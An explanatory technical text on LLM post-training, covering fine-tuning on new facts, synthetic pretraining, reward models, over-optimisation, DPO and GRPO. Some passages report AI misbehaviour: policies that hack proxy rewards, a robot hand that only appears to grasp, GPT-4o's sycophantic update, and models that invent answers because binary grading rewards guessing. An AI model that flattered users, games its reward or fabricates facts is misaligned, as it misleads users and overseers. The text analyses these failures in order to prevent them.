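The ten-digit serial number has $10^{10}$ possible values, so specifying it takes $\log_2 10^{10}$ bits, or about 33. One demonstration states all 33. A right-or-wrong reward has only two values, so it carries at most one bit per answer, and it carries a full bit only if the model is right half the time. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average information per answer is

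$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a model that guesses the digits, $p$ is $10^{-10}$ and $H$ is about 3.5 billionths of a bit. Nearly every guess scores zero, and each zero rules out only one of the ten billion possible numbers. The chance that any of 8,000 guesses earns a reward, roughly as many answers as DeepSeek generated at a time for R1, is about 8 in 10 million, so RL will almost certainly have no successful answer to reinforce.

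The argument is weaker when there are fewer possible answers. Specifying a birthday takes only 8.5 bits, and a model guessing at random has a 4% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 samples, so RL could eventually teach a birthday by rewarding lucky guesses. A grader that marked each digit separately would also help, since ten answers (ten zeros, ten ones and so on) would reveal the whole serial number. But whoever built such a grader would already have the fact and could put it in a training text instead.

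### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

A demonstration may state a fact without the model learning it well, or without side effects. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took one greedy answer, which always uses the most probable next token, and 16 sampled ones. That gave 170 answers per question, which they sorted as follows:

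| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, but some sampled answers are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm, since leaving them out gave nearly the same accuracy.

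After 50 passes the model reproduced every training answer, and the harm was plain. Across all the runs, test accuracy in per cent was approximately

$$36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model had learned to reproduce. Both effects kept their direction, but were smaller, on kinds of question absent from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model less accurate about who founded a company.

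Results were worst when the dataset contained only unknown facts. Test accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Between the same two points, accuracy on highly known facts, which the original model had always got right, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. So besides inventing answers where it had none, the model stopped giving many correct answers that it used to give reliably.

Early stopping and filtering out unknown examples both avoided most of this damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all test questions. Out of 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36 and wrong ones from 57 to about 22, a trade many users would accept.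 The experiment used one model and very short answers, though, and in long answers it is much harder to decide which details the model already knows.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain where the inventions come from. A model that cannot easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by learning what those answers look like as a group. In their account, it learns the single distribution that fits all of them best,

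$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$ and $L$ is the training loss. It then falls back on this blind guess when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in the second they were always B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

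Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to all the unfamiliar ones. The model then gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave that answer just as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The labels therefore have to match what the model being trained knows, so a developer can't simply reuse refusals written for another model.

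Kang and colleagues' account explains invented answers to unfamiliar questions better than it explains the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found on well-known ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work that may help explain that drop. According to that work, after a model learns new facts, the names in the new answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, where they could displace the right answer.

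*Inside-Out* (2025) later reported that a model can rank the right answer above every wrong candidate and still fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts. So a fact labelled "unknown" after 170 failed answers may still be in the model. But the label was a good guide to what SFT could bring out, since none of Gekhman and colleagues' models got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

### Many descriptions of the same fact

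A question–answer pair states a fact in one wording and one direction. A model trained to answer "What is the serial number of this machine?" may be unable to identify the machine from its serial number, a failure known as the *reversal curse*. Ordinary pre-training avoids this for well-known facts because they appear in hundreds of different documents, but a company's internal manual may state a fact only once.

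*Synthetic continued pre-training* adds the missing variety by generating new text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in each text, then write a new passage about how each pair or triple is related according to the text. An article with 30 of these has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a small collection can yield a lot of text. They generated 455 million tokens and trained the base model Llama 3 8B on them by ordinary next-token prediction, with some general web text mixed in.

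They then asked the model four-choice questions about the articles without showing it the text. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles alone lowered accuracy, and plain rephrasing helped much less than the passages about relations. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each equal gain required multiplying the amount of text by about the same factor. The model without this training reached 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt. Synthetic training gave about 80% of the gain from search, and combining the two raised accuracy to 62.6%.

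The new passages help a lot even though they contain no information beyond the articles. Yang and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose one sentence relates A to B and another relates B to C. A language model that memorises both sentences doesn't necessarily learn how A relates to C, but a synthetic passage can state that relation. In their simple model, training can eventually add everything that follows from the articles and nothing else, so accuracy must level off.

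The number of restatements a fact needs is less certain. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which five were enough, but uses 200 to 300 short documents for each invented entity in each language. *SPA* (2026) reached only 58.2% accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages with five generated texts per passage, and did better with 27. *KItCAT* (2026) reduces the number of paraphrases needed by corrupting some of the input tokens during training, but got its best results by using both.

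A model may also store a document and still be bad at answering questions about it. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, treat storage and use as separate problems. They trained a model on some documents with SFT, then used RL to teach it to answer questions about them. They subtracted the weights before RL from the weights after it and called the difference a skill vector. They then added this vector to a model that had learned different documents through SFT, with no RL on those documents. On questions about memorised Wikipedia passages, the combined model scored 56.9%, against 47.0% for SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data.

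Tang and colleagues also report that the weight changes from SFT and RL were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. Two random changes to so many weights would also be nearly orthogonal, but the finding is still somewhat informative because two separate SFT runs produced correlated changes. The measurement used only five documents.

### Recalling facts the model has stored

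In large models, poor recall may be a bigger problem than missing facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the frontier models had stored nearly all of them but often failed to recall them. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but could not give directly. Wikipedia is about the most favourable case, so these results are weak evidence about a company's private documents.

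*Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall facts that need no working out. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for recall failures by supplying only the first token of the right answer and checking whether the model can complete it. As a control, it also supplies first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally probable.

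RL can make recall more reliable even without reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions directly, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers during RL. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in per cent on four sets of questions.

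| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 63.5 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 29.5 | 62.4 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Repeated rejection sampling and SFT | 36.7 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 64.4 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| RL | 46.4 | 69.9 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

RL's lead was large on Natural Questions but small on PopQA, where SFT got most of the same gain. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also gained 15 points on Natural Questions, so larger models can benefit too. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped only slightly, because a wrong answer was often the most common one.

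To see which errors RL fixed, Yang and colleagues counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples before training. RL fixed about 52% of the errors where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% where it had never appeared. The model may already have been able to produce some of the answers that never appeared, since an answer with a 1% chance per sample fails to appear in 128 samples 28% of the time. Some of the fixes may also be better guesses rather than recalled facts. With 256 samples per question, the model before RL found most of the right answers that the trained model found, which fits the view that RL mainly made stored answers more probable.

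The same account explains the results on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions. The models initially answered around 4–5% correctly, and no method produced a useful improvement. Rare right answers can still help if there are enough of them. In a test on two easier datasets, training only on questions with no right answer in 128 samples gave 83% of the full improvement, because some right answers turned up later during RL. The grader must also mark right answers as correct. When it accepted only exact matches with the reference wording, the gain on Natural Questions fell from 13–16 points to 1–4.

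RL probably helps with facts outside its training data by teaching the model a better way to search its memory. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that their internal representations of facts were similar, while those of questions differed. Models distilled from reasoning models often copied the habit of correcting themselves without learning to search. RL on mathematics and code leaves room to improve factual recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step raised recall by only 0.8% on average. Its remedy was to train the models' reasoning with RL on trivia questions.

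### Teaching a model to say that it doesn't know

None of this recall training rewards a model for admitting ignorance. In *Beyond Reasoning*, "I don't know" earned the same reward of zero as a wrong answer, so guessing was the better choice whenever the guess had any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a general problem. They first show why a model pre-trained on error-free text still invents facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it failed to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the base model will invent answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

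Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but tests that mark answers only right or wrong push the other way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

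$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Kang and colleagues had already shown that RL responds to this kind of incentive. They gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. Under the second rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 60%, and a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance.

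Penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model to stop answering. Suppose a model answers every question and is right 30% of the time, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing 3 for each error. Its average score is $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$, and it can improve quickly by answering less often on all questions, including those it knows. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses how such a model drifts towards answering nothing. Once it rarely answers, few samples contain a right answer to reward, and the KL penalty that should pull it back towards the original model weakens too. A developer using penalties therefore needs to track the share of questions the model answers as well as its accuracy on them.

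### Facts from search and other tools

With a search tool, a new fact reaches the model as text in its context, so the one-bit limit on the reward no longer matters. If the serial number is in a parts database the model can query, the model has to write a working query and copy ten digits from the result to earn the reward. Even a 5% success rate gives RL successes to reinforce. The same kind of query then works for other machines, including ones the company adds to the database after training. The weights still don't contain the number, so without the database the model can only guess.

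Having the text doesn't guarantee a right answer. When Yang, Band and colleagues put the complete article in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 72.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 86.1%. The difference comes from the models' skill in using the text rather than from missing facts.

In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model had memorised tool documentation through SFT. When a user asked for a post from a private Instagram account, the model recalled the right tool, but after the tool returned an error, the model tried to call tools that don't exist. With the RL-derived skill vector added, it handled the error, and average success on a benchmark of such tasks rose by 10.3 points.

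Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still favours an invented answer over a report that the search failed. RL with search therefore needs a reward that scores that report above a wrong answer.

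## Reward models: scoring answers the model has not yet given

Developers rely on a reward model trained on people's choices between answers when a program cannot check the answer, as it could the ten digits of a serial number. Judging whether a summary is fair or advice is sensible is this kind of task.

Judging which of two answers is better is usually easier than writing a good one. Many people who could not write a clear explanation of a tax rule can tell which of two explanations is clearer, so comparisons can teach a model to write better answers than its labellers could. Comparisons also provide the negative examples that SFT lacks. If a labeller prefers C to A on the four-answer maths prompt, that preference is a reason to make A less likely.

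### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set it out in *RewardBench 2*, each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

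The model predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, the 73% preference from InstructGPT when the gap is 1, and an 88% preference when the gap is 2. Developers usually take a language model, replace its token-predicting layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it with InstructGPT's loss, which is $-\ln P$ for the choices labellers made. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller agrees with the scores and 1.31 when they disagree. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer the first answer, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss, because a wider gap would add more loss for the 27 who disagree than it would remove for the 73 who agree.

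Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the predicted preferences. These differences add up across comparisons. If C scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than A, the model predicts that 88% of labellers would prefer C to A, even if nobody compared them. Because the network computes the score from the text, it can score any answer, including answers unlike those the labellers compared.

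### The policy moves away from the compared answers

RL needs those numbers, but they are the least reliable ones. Suppose labellers compare pairs sampled from the four-answer policy. About one pair in ten includes C, and one in 500 includes D. If RL later makes D common, the reward for a typical answer will depend on a handful of labels, or on whatever pattern the network learned from other answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology.

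High accuracy on the original pairs does not rule this out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the reward model needs to be accurate on the answers that optimisation will favour, which tend to be high-scoring answers that are rare in the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the SFT policy's answers need not converge on the best fit for the updated policy's answers, however many comparisons it is trained on.

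### How far a policy can go before it gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of the labellers. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which stood in for the true score.

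They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, with no change to the policy's weights. The other method was RL. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

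The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient of the same name. At the peak the slope is zero, so $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d = 0$ for RL. Solving these gives:

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
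| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The best-of-n score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, though a caption in the paper gives this as the maximum score itself. With invented RL constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 (a KL of 20) and returns to its starting value at a KL of about 148. Best-of-n rarely reaches a KL that large. Its KL is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for a thousand samples and only 10 for 60,000. KL is therefore of little use for judging which of two different methods has over-optimised more. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small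 distances.

In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from ten samples, but from a hundred it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score.

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance, the true score rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers tended to be better in the comparisons, the policy may write answers far longer than anyone wants.

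Optimising against larger proxies gave better gold scores, mainly because $\beta$ was smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same 2,000 four times did not help. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL as the smaller one's.

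They found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A KL budget of $K$ lets a policy do about as well as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. The smaller number sets the limit:

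$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so those results barely distinguish the two. Tests with larger proxies favoured the square root. With either curve, the returns from adding comparisons diminish steeply. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates RL, so they do not show that the formula holds for RL training.

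*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models used as judges. Larger judges and larger policies were both associated with a higher peak score, but the fit has six coefficients for 16 configurations, so it is not much use for prediction.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites examples from 2020 and 2022, and describes the method as effective but expensive and slow. Meta did this routinely for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting human comparisons of its latest chat models' answers in weekly batches.

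Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their RL curve. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d) + \beta d\ln k$$

so refreshing adds $\beta d \ln k$. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the labeller. With one round of comparisons, the true score fell below its starting level once KL passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive at the same KL, but most of the improvement had come by the third. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from the SFT model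 in every round also helped, because a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. The safest method therefore takes more computation, since the training set keeps growing and each round discards the previous policy.

Another option is to reuse the old comparisons instead of collecting new ones, but give more weight to answers the model now gives more often. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* got better summaries and chat answers this way. However, the method needs the SFT policy's probability for every answer in the dataset, and it can't help with answers that were never compared.

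A KL penalty needs no new labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. It also deducts as much from a policy that needs to move a long way from a poor SFT model as from one that moves the same distance and exploits the reward model.

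Developers can also score each answer with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score, though this takes more computation during RL. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When the reward models were small, averaging their scores was hardly better than using the newest one alone. With reward models about twice as large, both the average and the lowest score came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons. An ensemble is unlikely to help with a mistake that all its members learned from the same labellers.

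Another approach is to have a language model score answers against a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should do. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but a policy can satisfy every item and still get worse in ways the list doesn't cover. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to treat rubrics, verifier rules and thresholds as parts of the reward and to record each version. It also recommends looking for answers with unusually high rewards that independent checks do not support.

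### Verifiers make mistakes too

A verifier doesn't learn from comparisons, so it has no training distribution for the policy to leave. It can still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Malik and colleagues checked every maths item in their benchmark by hand because programs don't reliably find the final answer in a text. They also used programs to check whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding the letter u. A program can test that perfectly, but a useless answer could pass, so they checked by hand that following the instruction had not made the answer worse in other ways.

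A verifier's small error rate matters most on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, 98% of the rewarded answers are right. If the policy is right 1% of the time, only about a third are, and RL will mostly reinforce mistakes. The error rate can also rise during training, because RL makes the wrong answers that pass more common. A developer should check a sample of rewarded answers by hand, especially on problems the policy rarely solves.

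Verifiers are still the better choice for exact requirements. When only one of four answers followed a precise instruction, the reward model with the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 picked that answer just 66% of the time. A reward model can score the parts of the task that a program cannot check.

### Choosing a reward model for training

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the better answer higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RL.

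RewardBench 2 has newer and harder questions. Malik and colleagues tested how well its scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. For RL, they used 17 reward models to train the same policy. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they and the policy had started from different models. Malik and colleagues advise applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

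*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reward model needs more than accuracy. RL learns from differences between the scores of answers the policy samples. Suppose labellers prefer D to C, C to B and B to A, and a reward model scores them 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Every ranking is correct, but 99.9% of the policy's samples are A, B or C, whose scores are nearly the same. A cruder model gives 0 to A, the only wrong answer, and 1 to the rest, so it separates right from wrong clearly but cannot rank the right answers. The variance of the scores over the policy's samples is about 0.001 for the accurate model and 0.21 for the crude one. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power $-1/3$. The minimum time is therefore about six times longer with the accurate model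 than with the crude one.

They tested this by training five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between answers in an existing dataset. They also squeezed the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of these rewards.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
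|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass over the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy had a negative correlation. This is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, since there were only seven rewards and the two perfectly accurate ones both had low variance. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's answers tended to cause reward hacking. A benchmark built from the dataset's answers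 would have ranked the reward model in the third row above the one in the first.

Best-of-n only requires the right answer to rank first, by any margin, which may be why a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than RL results. For RL, a more useful test is to sample answers from the policy, label some of them, and check both the reward model's ranking and the spread of its scores. The test needs repeating for each policy, since Razin and colleagues found that different policies learned best from different reward models.

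A good reward can stay accurate through some change in the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four other models to adjust a judge's scores to match the true chance of a correct answer, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the scoring method fixed. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, even as its answers changed. But each run covered only 25,600 answers, about three times what DeepSeek generated at once for R1, so over-optimisation could still have appeared later. The trained policy also gained only part of the better reward's advantage, because some groups of answers gave it almost nothing to learn from.

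### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

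Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. At first, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025).

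OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and does not report an experiment that removed the new reward but kept the other changes. How much the ratings contributed to the failure is therefore unknown. The user trial could hardly have caught the failure because, like the ratings, it measured whether people liked the answers. A developer who adds a reward needs at least one test that measures something other than what the reward measures.

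### Errors the graders cannot see

The user ratings may have accurately recorded what people liked at that moment. A more accurate model of those ratings would have been just as sycophantic. Gao and colleagues also distinguish a reward model that fails to match its labels from labels that fail to match what people want. Their experiments cover only the first problem. As an example of the second, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

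Even the gold model made this kind of mistake on the riddle, scoring an answer about a pothole at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would also have scored the pothole answer higher.

More labels do not help when labellers share a bias, since the reward model learns the bias more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows how RL can then amplify it. At the theoretical optimum, a bias that adds $\Delta r$ to one answer's score multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer rather than another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bias of 0.2 makes the odds 7.4 times as high.

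If labellers can't tell that a citation is false, their choices don't train the reward model to penalise it, and the model may favour answers that include it if it looks convincing. Refreshing the comparisons, adding an ensemble or tightening the KL penalty doesn't fix this. The labels have to improve, which could mean giving labellers more time, access to the cited source or a program that checks the citation.

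### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, can do without a separate reward model because the best policy under KL-penalised RL contains its own reward. For each answer, that reward is $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss:

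$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. DPO is about as simple to run as SFT because the model does not have to generate answers during training. It can also work as well as RL. In Malik and colleagues' tests, DPO raised the starting model's average score across nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.3, and RL with a decent reward model gave similar results.

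The DPO loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose a labeller prefers C to A on the maths prompt, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training doubles C's probability and halves A's, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. If training halves C's probability but cuts A's to a tenth, the loss falls further, to 0.616. In the second case, the preferred answer has become less likely, and most of the probability has gone to answers outside the comparison. On this prompt those are B and D, which are both right. In a real model they could be anything, and DPO would not sample them. RL would, although the reward model might score them wrongly.

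Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' RL curve also fits DPO-type methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary reward models with the DPO expression used to rank answers. The DPO version was less reliable when the wording of the answers changed, but as good or better when the subject changed.

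Results also depend on where the compared answers come from. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) tried six arrangements for each method, some of which began with SFT on the preferred answers to bring the model closer to the data. In several cases, DPO did better with random pairs than with pairs of the best and worst answers, contrary to common belief. If a failure appears only in answers the model started giving after the comparisons were collected, more DPO on the same data is unlikely to fix it. The developer can sample new pairs from the current model, get them labeled and repeat DPO, but this needs as many labels as refreshing a reward model.

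## Reinforcement learning: making some of the model's own answers more likely

Reinforcement learning trains on new answers from the model as it changes, unlike DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. The examples below mostly use a verifier that gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one.

### One update

A common algorithm for training reasoning models is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for R1. One update has four steps:

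1. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

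For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers, the advantage and the direction of the update are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

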